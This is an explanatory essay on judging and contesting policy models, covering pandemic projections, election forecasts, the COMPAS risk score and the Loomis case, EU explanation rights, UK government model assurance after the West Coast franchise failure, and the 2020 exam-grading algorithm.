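van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that Imperial's Report 9 changed the epidemic it described. It may have done so first through the government's scientific advisers. By 9 March 2020, SAGE was recommending that ministers adopt some combination of measures from a list. It discussed Imperial's paper on 16 March, and two days later it recommended closing schools immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose account they use, suggests that Imperial's graph of demand for critical care may have been the first sign some members had of how far it would exceed the supply of beds.

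The report also influenced ministers, who dropped their mitigation strategy on the day it came out and adopted almost all of its recommended measures within days. Its effect on the public is less certain. People in many places cut their contacts before any rule required it, but they may have been reacting to news of rising cases rather than projections.

If the public did react to the projections, the model's output affected one of its most influential inputs, the effect of distancing on contacts in the community. Van Basshuysen and colleagues illustrate this with a German rule that let a household meet one other person at a time. People could obey it by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend all winter, and their choice probably depended on how dangerous the epidemic seemed.

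They don't regard Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths as a failed prediction, because it was conditional on nobody acting. They compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks the doctor incompetent. They therefore propose judging a pandemic model partly by its effects, but only in retrospect. They call adjusting a model to produce a desired reaction "wishful modelling". The ministry in the toy case would be doing much the same if it published 500 as a forecast.

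### Win probabilities and turnout

Publishing a candidate's chance of winning might also change the election. Westwood and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans on a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. The researchers randomly set the candidate's expected vote share between 45 and 55 per cent. Some people saw the vote share, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, which ranged from 13 to 87 per cent, and some saw both. People who read that the candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected 56.5 per cent on average, while those who saw the same forecast as an 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only the chance of winning gave roughly that number as the vote share.

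About 93 per cent of people in every group said they would vote. Saying so takes no effort, so the second experiment charged people to vote. In an online game, 1,171 players received $15 and were randomly assigned to a team in each of five rounds. Voting cost a player $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both set at random. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from even reduced voting by 3.4 per cent, and moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9 per cent. The vote share had no detectable effect.

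Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that their game differs from an election. Players may have felt that a single vote counted for more than it does in a real race, though it made no difference whether they were told the group had about 32 members or about 512. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, also found that people misread win probabilities, but found no significant effect on whether they intended to vote. That evidence comes from 854 people, too few to rule out a small effect, and has the same weakness as the 93 per cent figure.

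Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed people to be underconfident. His objection has some basis, since people who saw an 87 per cent chance estimated it at only 70. But they also expected a landslide, and the experiments don't show which of the two beliefs discourages voting. Andrew Gelman, in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), agreed that win probabilities mislead people, but wrote "I just don't know" about whether they could swing an election.

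Urminsky's best argument is that people misread the odds more when the lead is larger, but a larger lead also takes a larger drop in turnout to overturn. If a candidate leads by 50.5 to 49.5, the result flips when 2 per cent of the leader's supporters stay at home and all the opponent's supporters vote, but people misread the odds only slightly in a race that close. At 55 to 45 they misread them badly, but 18 per cent of the leader's supporters would have to stay at home.

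These sums also assume that only one side loses voters. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that being ahead or behind affected whether people voted. If both sides lose voters equally, turnout falls but the same candidate wins. A forecast could cause the favourite to lose if the favourite's supporters saw it more often than the other side's did. In 2016 the audience for forecasting sites leaned left, and more than 30 per cent of Democrats in a national survey expected a comfortable win for one candidate. This makes such an effect possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

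Most evidence from real elections concerns information other than forecasts. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, but exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do. Telephone calls telling people that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards with the same message had no effect. A forecast did appear to move investors on election night in 2018, when partial counts skewed FiveThirtyEight's live model and it briefly gave Republicans a 60 per cent chance of holding the House of Representatives. Betting odds and government bond yields rose soon afterwards.

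### Telling a success from an excuse

When a projection helps to prevent the outcome it predicts, people can check it only by examining its assumptions, such as the fatality rate and the expected response to each policy. Modellers should therefore publish these assumptions, with the code, before the decision. If they publish them afterwards, ministers will have acted on an unchecked number, and critics will suspect that the modellers adjusted the assumptions to fit what happened.

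The claim that a warning prevented the projected deaths can be tested, because a warning can work only if people act on it in time. Without such a test, a modeller could use the claim to excuse any projection that proved too high. A projection of 500,000 deaths would have been wrong if only 100,000 people had died and travel and contact surveys showed that people had carried on as usual.

Critics can also score some parts of a projection, such as deaths over the next fortnight, since most of the people who will die by then are already infected. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with the scenario closest to the policy the government adopted. Report 9 does poorly on that test because its suppression scenarios projected fewer deaths than Britain recorded. The success of the warning can't excuse this error, since a successful warning would have reduced deaths. The test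 is imperfect because no scenario exactly matched the British lockdown and the scenarios left out voluntary changes in behaviour.

Another way is to compare regions that acted differently. If two similar regions receive the same projection and only one imposes restrictions, deaths in the other should show what happens without them. But Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models* cautions that the same pathogen can behave differently in different populations, so a gap in deaths may have other causes. People in the region without restrictions may also have seen the projection and stayed at home, in which case deaths there would be lower than projected even if the model was sound.

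Modellers can make the excuse harder to abuse by stating in advance which results would count against their model. For instance, the ministry could say that its model is wrong if contacts hardly fall and fewer than 300,000 people die.

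## Contesting a score about oneself

A defendant or benefit claimant is often the best witness to the facts behind their own score, whereas an ordinary citizen knows few of the facts behind a forecast of national deaths better than the forecasters do. American law has long treated the two cases differently. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, cites two Supreme Court rulings on local taxes. In 1908 the court held that Denver owed a hearing to property owners whom it had taxed according to their individual circumstances. In 1915 it refused a hearing over a tax increase that applied to everyone, because a government can't hear every taxpayer before it makes a general rule. Citron argues that computer systems blur this distinction. A program that decides benefit claims applies a general rule and judges an individual case in one step, and programmers often alter the rule when they turn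 it into code.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a model's output about them and have it corrected. People need to know that the score exists, see the entries behind it, find out whether a wrong entry made a difference, and reach somebody who can correct the score before the decision takes effect. Publishing the formula isn't enough, because claimants may still not know what the agency has recorded about them. An explanation isn't enough either, because the caseworker who gives it may have no power to change the score.

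### One arrest too many

Suppose a county scores defendants to help judges decide whom to hold in jail until trial:

- 2 points for being under 25
- 2 points for ever having missed a court date
- 1 point for each past arrest, up to five

A score of 7 or more means "high risk". A 23-year-old woman has one missed court date and two arrests, so she should score 6. But the city police and the county sheriff both recorded one of the arrests, so a clerk enters three and she scores 7.

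| What she can see | What she can work out |
|---|---|
| The label "high risk" | Nothing. The label might be correct. |
| Her score and the entries | The arrest count is wrong, but she can't tell whether it matters. The formula might treat two arrests and three alike. |
| Her score and the formula | Her own sum comes to 6, not 7. Only arrests count in single points, so the error must be there. |
| Her score, the entries and the formula | The clerk entered three arrests, and the extra one put her over the line. |

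She could also settle the matter by having the county correct the entry and rerun the program, even if the formula were secret or had a billion weights. Eisai wanted NICE's working spreadsheet for much the same reason. A rerun would not help her argue that arrests without a conviction shouldn't count, or that the threshold should be eight. She would need to know the rule to make those arguments, and if she won, other people's scores would change too.

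### Eric Loomis and COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial risk score that some American courts consult, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending and separately for violent reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, collects answers to 137 questions from defendants and their criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these questions concern a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. But one input can summarise many answers. The company's guide gives a formula for violent reoffending that adds subscales for history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with earlier orders, then subtracts amounts for the defendant's age and age at first arrest. The three subscales together draw on up to 26 answers. The guide shows each weight only as the letter w. ProPublica's 2016 investigation,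 *Machine Bias*, reported that Northpointe had described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

The leading case on this secrecy is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high on all three of its scales, including the one that covers the period before trial. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge mentioned the chart when he ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years under supervision.

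Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that nobody could check the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with their answers, including his 12 past arrests, so he could have pointed out any mistakes and argued that other facts made the score misleading. But he still could not check how the answers affected his score. If the report had said 12 arrests when the true number was 11, Loomis could have corrected it without learning whether his score should change.

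The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the maker keeps the weights secret;
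- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
- its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this, but any judge can make that claim afterwards. He had also listed Loomis's criminal record, history on supervision and risk score as separate reasons for the sentence. According to Northpointe's guide, the score depends largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same facts twice without being able to tell to what extent.

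The justices knew little more than Loomis about how COMPAS worked. Loomis believed that being male raised his score, while the state said that COMPAS only compared him with other men. The court approved the use of gender without finding out which was true. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. But the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stands.

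### Two kinds of fairness

Seven weeks before that ruling, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* set out the evidence behind the investigation. Its reporters had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
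|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups, which is the comparison in the last row. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

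Both sets of figures can be correct, because 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones were recorded as reoffending. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend and 25 of every 100 in another. A score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 25 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 13 per cent. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, an imperfect score can't be equal on all three measures. Choosing which measures to equalise means deciding whom it is worse to misjudge, and disclosing the formula would not settle that. The data also record charges, not crimes, so uneven policing would distort every row.

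Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also made an error in assembling its data, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. Correcting it barely changed the figures in the first two rows. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data and code.

A defendant can use such figures to argue that a court shouldn't use COMPAS, but not to correct a score. A black defendant rated high risk can't show that he is among the 45 per cent, because nobody will know for two years whether he reoffends, and if the judge sends him to prison, perhaps nobody ever will. The figures are also getting old. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, describes how the Broward file became a standard test for research on fair algorithms, often without regard to how criminal justice works. Much of what researchers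 know about COMPAS therefore still comes from one Florida county more than ten years ago. Crime patterns have changed since then, and the Wisconsin court said such tools need constant checking against changing populations.

### Errors that a defendant can't trace

Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, had much the same problem as the woman with the extra arrest. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that he found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had denied him parole. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Rerunning COMPAS with the correct answer would have shown whether it had.

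Nobody knows how common such errors are. ProPublica estimated that mistakes in names and dates of birth had led it to match nearly 4 per cent of people to the wrong criminal record. If clerks got 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 75 per cent of forms with 137 questions would contain at least one error. That is a lower risk than Rudin and colleagues suggest when they warn that, at this rate, a form with more than 100 questions could contain several errors for almost everyone. The violent-reoffending score uses at most 26 of the answers, and about 23 per cent of forms would have an error in at least one of those.

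Rudin and colleagues also found Broward defendants whose low scores are hard to explain. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, yet received the lowest possible score for violence. Outsiders can't tell whether the clerks left out part of his record or the formula gives it surprisingly little weight.

The researchers tried to work out Northpointe's formula from the scores. For each age, they found the defendants with the lowest raw scores, who usually had no criminal record, and assumed that those scores reflected only age. Plotted against age, the minimum scores followed a curve, although the formula in Northpointe's guide implies a straight line. Northpointe answered that the guide's formula was an informal description. After removing the effect of age, the researchers found that adding race hardly improved their predictions of the scores. They concluded that ProPublica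 had been wrong to say that race still raised scores after allowing for age and criminal record. They acknowledge that only Northpointe can confirm this.

In its reply, Northpointe said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), by the same researchers, points out that giving an agency access doesn't give it to the person being scored. The paper also approves of the company's effort, then under way, to make its model public under a patent.

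A public formula would not prevent errors in the data entered into it. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, which made him look safer than he was. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. He had no reason to report the mistake. Letting people contest their scores will uncover errors that hurt them, but somebody else has to look for errors in their favor.

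### Scores that courts rejected

Other courts have been less accepting of secret scores. Houston's school district used "value-added" scores, which compare pupils' test results with a model's predictions, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept the method secret. Neither the teachers nor their union's expert, who had more access to the code than any teacher would get, could recompute the scores. Because the scores depended on one another, correcting one could mean recalculating them all.

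In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. He accepted that the company SAS was entitled to keep its formula secret, but reasoned that if secrecy made a fair dismissal impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

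The teachers got further in court than Loomis, although he faced prison and they faced losing their jobs. One difference is that the Wisconsin court believed the score had hardly affected his sentence, whereas in Houston a low score could be the main reason for a dismissal. The Houston judge also asked whether teachers could recompute their scores, while the Wisconsin court thought it enough that Loomis could check the entries.

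An Arkansas case shows why checking the entries may not be enough. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how the state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm in 2016. The algorithm cut an amputee's hours of home care because he had "no foot problems". The entry was true in a sense, but the rule that used it was absurd. State officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and a federal judge stopped them from using it.

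People flagged by the Dutch government's SyRI system couldn't contest the result because they didn't know they had been flagged. SyRI combined records on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to select people for fraud investigations. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because it gave people too little protection and the court could not check how the model worked. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but worried that it might, since the government had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

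### The European right to an explanation

European Union data-protection law gives people rights over decisions that machines make about them without meaningful human involvement. When such a decision has serious effects, they can usually ask for a person to review it and can contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". (Separate rules apply to police and criminal courts.)

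Lenders often buy credit scores from another company. The lender makes the decision but may not know how the score was calculated, and the company that calculated it can say that it made no decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency then has to justify and explain the score. Loomis faced a similar gap, because the judge didn't know the formula and the company did not decide the sentence, but the Wisconsin court did not close it.

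An Austrian mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually used, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data affected the result and how. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data might be.

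Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. At least one independent body therefore sees the secret formula, but the customer may still never see the part that matters most and has to rely on that body's judgment that it is sound.

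The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use "high-risk" systems, including those that judge creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or assess a person's risk of reoffending. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among these duties. People affected by a decision will be able to ask the organisation that made it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

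Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the AI Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rulings on credit scores apply in the meantime, and they will still matter afterwards for simple scores, because the AI Act does not cover a program that only carries out rules written by people. If officials had written the county's points table by hand, it would probably fall outside the Act but remain subject to data-protection law.

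### Whether a simple public formula can do as well

If a public formula predicted reoffending as well as a secret one, courts would lose no accuracy by using it. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal-justice expertise, and that a formula with two features did nearly as well. Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case cites an earlier study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues report similar results on several datasets, using rules short enough for a judge to memorise.

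The maker of COMPAS objects that the two-feature formula was probably developed and tested on the same sample, which can make a formula look better than it is. This is a real danger for a model with hundreds of inputs, but a formula with two inputs, fitted to thousands of defendants, is much less prone to fitting the quirks of its sample. A better objection is that COMPAS does more than predict. A probation officer can't tell from age and past offences whether somebody needs housing or drug treatment. That is a reason to keep the questions about needs, which Loomis didn't contest, but not to hide the risk formula.

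Some studies support Northpointe's COMPAS. A New York State study found its predictions satisfactory, with 71 per cent accuracy, and ProPublica's own analysis found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones. These studies are evidence that COMPAS works better than guessing, but not that it works better than a short public formula. The evidence for short formulas comes mostly from predicting reoffending, where age and past offences carry much of the available information, so it may not apply to tasks such as reading medical scans.

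Two equally accurate formulas can also rate the same person differently. If each is right about 65 defendants in 100, they could disagree about as many as 70, because each may be right about all 35 defendants the other gets wrong. If COMPAS rates a defendant high risk and an equally accurate public formula rates the same defendant low risk, the defendant has a good reason to ask why the court prefers COMPAS.

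Some American courts already use tools with published factors, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* uses as its example. Rudin and colleagues give an even shorter rule, though they don't recommend using it. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A 21-year-old with one prior offence whose record lists two could spot the error and its effect in seconds. Anyone can also see that the rule predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and object to it. The Wisconsin justices, by contrast, approved COMPAS's use of gender without knowing how it used gender.

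## Who answers for a decision based on a model

Suppose the county corrects the score of the woman with the extra arrest only after she has spent a month in jail. She may want to know who was responsible. A clerk counted one arrest twice, a company wrote the formula, an official set the threshold at seven, and a judge saw "high risk" and ordered her detained.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, face judgement on it and put it right. A model can weaken each part of this. In the woman's case, several people each made part of the decision, so no one is clearly responsible for it. The judge has to give reasons but can't explain how the score was produced, and the company that could explain it has no duty to tell her. A court that reviews the case may be unable to tell whether the formula was at fault, as the Wisconsin justices were with COMPAS. Correcting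 her score won't give her back the month she lost, and it won't help other defendants if the fault lies in the formula.

Everyone involved also has a reasonable defence. The company can say that it made no decision, the analyst that reporting the score was only advice, and the judge that ignoring the best evidence available would have been reckless. Even if they are all right, the woman has nobody to hold to account. The court in *Sierra Club v. Costle* held that American agencies stay responsible for a policy whatever their model indicates. The British government has been trying to apply that principle within its departments since 2012, when it had to cancel a railway contract partly because of a model.

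### The West Coast franchise

In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited companies to bid to run trains on the InterCity West Coast line for 13 years and four months. A company that promised too much might become insolvent and walk away. The department therefore planned to require a reserve, called a subordinated loan facility, from the owners of a risky bidder. The Laidlaw Inquiry, which investigated afterwards, describes how a model was supposed to set its size:

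1. Simulate the franchise in 500 versions of the future economy.
2. Count the versions in which the bidder fails.
3. If the bidder fails in more than 4.4 per cent of them, which is 22, increase the loan until it doesn't.

The department had originally built this model to adjust franchise payments when the economy grew faster or slower than expected. Its results were in constant prices, but officials read them as cash, which made the loan figures nearly 50 per cent too low. The model also assumed that revenue changes by 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in national income, but the department had told bidders it would use 1.8 per cent to adjust their forecasts. If the economy turned out 5 per cent smaller than expected, revenue would fall by 7 per cent on the first assumption and 9 per cent on the second.

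Bidders could not find these errors because the department did not show them the model. Officials knew that withholding it might provoke a legal challenge, but so might releasing it, since bidders would see that it was an internal tool. They sent bidders written guidance with a one-page "Ready Reckoner" instead.

In June a committee of senior officials departed from that guidance, set the loans by its own judgement and treated bidders inconsistently. Within days the department's outside lawyers raised a concern with the project's leader and in-house lawyers. The department announced seven weeks later that FirstGroup had won, but it seems nobody had given senior officials or ministers a full account by then, and some of the reports they received were inaccurate. Theresa Villiers, the rail minister, approved the award without being told how the department had calculated the loan, according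 to *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012). Virgin, which ran the line and had lost the competition, went to court. Officials found the errors while preparing their defence, and the department cancelled the competition on 3 October.

The inquiry held the department responsible, not its outside advisers, but did not say which officials were to blame. The department had told its investigators not to ask officials about their personal accountability, because that might prejudice separate personnel investigations. The Department for Transport's *West Coast Main Line* (2012) states that Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, was also a non-executive member of the department's board. He had attended the meeting at which a committee approved the invitation to bid. His report is still severe, and finds "a culture of limited ownership" among those who should have passed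 the warnings on. The remedy was a two-year extension of Virgin's contract and a new competition later. Virgin could obtain a remedy because it had the money and the legal right to sue.

### The Macpherson review

Later that month the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments checked their models. The resulting *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (HM Treasury, 2013) recommends that every important model have a single "senior responsible owner" from its design to its retirement. When officials send a minister a result from the model, the owner should confirm that somebody has checked it properly, and that its users understand its limits and are using it appropriately. The department's accounting officer, the civil servant who answers to Parliament for its spending, should confirm each year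 that the system of checks is working.

An owner of the West Coast model would have had to sign a statement that it was suitable for calculating loans. That might not have exposed the confusion over prices, but the owner would have found it hard to sign without noticing that the model had been built for another purpose.

Many organisations also told Macpherson's team that analysts must be able to say "no" when officials rely too heavily on a result. Some wanted a "no-blame" culture, and one department held regular meetings at which each modeller described a recent mistake. Others wanted poor checking to affect promotions and bonuses. Managers can do both if they punish people for skipping a check or hiding an error, but not for making a mistake. The Department for Education came close to this after it miscalculated school funding for 2024–25, when it commissioned and published an independent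 review that praised the team for taking responsibility.

### Four roles in the AQuA Book

The review led to the government's AQuA Book, first published in 2015. The Government Analysis Function's second edition, of June 2025, divides responsibility among four roles. The West Coast case shows what can go wrong in each:

| Role | Duty | On the West Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis, agrees the plan and uses the result within its limits | Officials wanted a loan figure from a model built for another purpose |
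| Analyst | Designs, carries out, tests and documents the work | Officials mistook constant prices for cash |
| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's tests, adds others and reports errors | Reviews identified serious risks, but the deadline took priority |
| Approver | Scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate | Senior officials relied on inaccurate reports |

If a committee fills a role, one person, such as its chair, is accountable for that role. One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

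The amount of checking depends on the risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with the damage it would do. Analysts usually can't change the damage, so they have to reduce the likelihood. For a simple calculation with minor consequences, a colleague's review may be enough. A complex model used to distribute money to every school may need outside experts or a full external audit. If a high risk remains and the department has to go ahead, the commissioner should at least fully understand that risk. The log of assumptions described earlier links each disputed figure to the person who chose it and the person who signed it off.

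The strictest expectations apply to "business critical" models, which strongly influence spending or operations, are needed to carry out a department's business plan, or could have serious financial, legal or reputational consequences if they contain an error. This definition mostly concerns harm to the department. A score that wrongly stopped payments to 300 families might cost the department little, and would count as critical only if the families sued or the press reported it. The guidance on proportionate checking also mentions effects on the public, so a careful official could still give such a score more scrutiny.

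For black box models, the approver must sign off that the department has dealt with the risks and ethical questions, and the commissioner should receive regular reports on whether the model still performs well. The department stays accountable when it uses a supplier, but the supplier may fill all three roles of analyst, assurer and approver, provided the analyst and assurer are separate people. A department that agrees to this for a secret formula has only the supplier's word that someone checked it. The department could avoid this by assuring the model itself or hiring another firm to do so.

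Departments should publish a list of their business critical models at least once a year. They may leave a model out for reasons including commercial interests, national security, unfinished policy and the possibility that people will change their behaviour if they know about it. They do not have to publish the models themselves. The book therefore provides names and explanations inside government, where auditors and Parliament can ask for them, but gives no remedy to people harmed by a model.

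Practice has lagged behind the guidance. *Financial modelling in government* (2022), by Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office, found that the person checking a model usually worked in the same team as the analyst. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, its auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified before the audit. The National Audit Office could not identify any single body responsible for modelling standards across government.

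### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced schools to close in 2020, Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, cancelled the summer exams. He told Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to award grades that followed a similar pattern to previous years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model worked out a set of grades for each school from its results over the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in rank order. If the model allowed two grades of A or above among a school's 20 chemistry pupils, the pupil ranked third got a B at best, whatever grade the teacher had submitted.

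The method gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, where past results are a poor guide, and used only teachers' grades for groups of five or fewer. Teachers' grades were generous, and small classes are common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2 points in comprehensives.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and 39.1 per cent of the grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. Ofqual published the full method the same day, in a report of more than 300 pages. It had consulted on the principles in the spring. The Royal Statistical Society proposed two experts for Ofqual's advisory group, but they never joined because the society objected to the confidentiality agreement. Pupils who thought their grade unfair had no clear way to challenge it. On 15 August Ofqual issued rules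 for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Two days later the government abandoned the model and gave pupils the grades their teachers had submitted, or the model's grades where those were higher.

On 26 August 2020 Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, had resigned the day before, and the government removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in the Department for Education, the same day Johnson spoke. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, kept his post for another year.

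The model did what the instruction required, although "mutant" suggests that it did something its makers had not intended. If teachers are generous and the national pattern of grades has to stay the same, some pupils' grades must fall. Fitting each school's ranked pupils to its past results then hurts strong pupils at schools with weak records most. Preventing grade inflation was a defensible aim because it protects the value of earlier pupils' grades, but it was a political choice, made by the minister. Ofqual was responsible for the treatment of small classes and for the failure to prepare workable appeals. Its chairman, Roger Taylor, told MPs that Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had decided otherwise. Taylor also acknowledged that it had been a mistake to think the public would accept calculated grades.

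Publishing the method helped because anyone could trace the lowered grades to the instruction and not to a bug, but it came too late to prevent the harm. If Ofqual had published the model and its effect on individual schools in July, teachers could have objected before universities started to withdraw offers.

### "Following the science"

During the pandemic, British ministers often said they were "following the science", which made policy sound like the output of a model. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), balancing competing considerations is the job of elected politicians, and the phrase is unhelpful if it obscures that. The Institute for Government, a think tank, concluded in 2020 that ministers were looking to scientists for judgements that only politicians can make.

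Scientists were also limiting their work to what they thought ministers would accept, while ministers waited for them to say what was necessary. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that they were slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether such measures were "politically acceptable". Nobody could have discovered this by inspecting CovidSim's code. At his first meeting, Robert Hoyle, a scientific adviser in Wales, asked what the strategy was and learned only that it was to reduce harm.

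The scientific advisory group, SAGE, gave its advice in minutes that set out a consensus. Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally included how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and so steers the decision. Chris Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, though he and Patrick Vallance also described the range of opinion in spoken briefings. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He said that a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's view.

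Hallett concluded that the consensus approach worked on balance. One of the group's modellers said that it caused a delay of at most two days. Hallett recommends that future minutes state the level of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options. The critic Roger Pielke goes further in *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that political leaders need policy advice*, arguing that SAGE was incapable of advising on policy options and instead presented a preferred course. Offering a range would meet part of that objection. Ministers given four options, with the projected deaths and hospital admissions for each, would have to explain why they picked one and could not say that they had no choice. SAGE would still need economists to estimate the costs.

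Whitty and Vallance also chose not to report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, to protect its independence. James Rubin, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, said that its advice often seemed to vanish "into a black hole". The lack of feedback made it hard for modellers to warn that a minister had misread a projection, and only Whitty and Vallance were well placed to do so. Preventing such misreadings was supposed to be one of the duties of Macpherson's model owner.

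The phrase did not protect scientists from criticism, and some of it was fair. Vallance admitted that they had been "wrong" to believe they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's overall verdict on the four UK governments was "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It came more than five years after the first lockdown, when Johnson and his ministers had left office, and a public inquiry in Britain cannot rule on anyone's legal liability. SAGE's papers started to appear on 29 May 2020, over two months into the lockdown. Publishing such papers earlier would let the public judge ministers while they can still change course.

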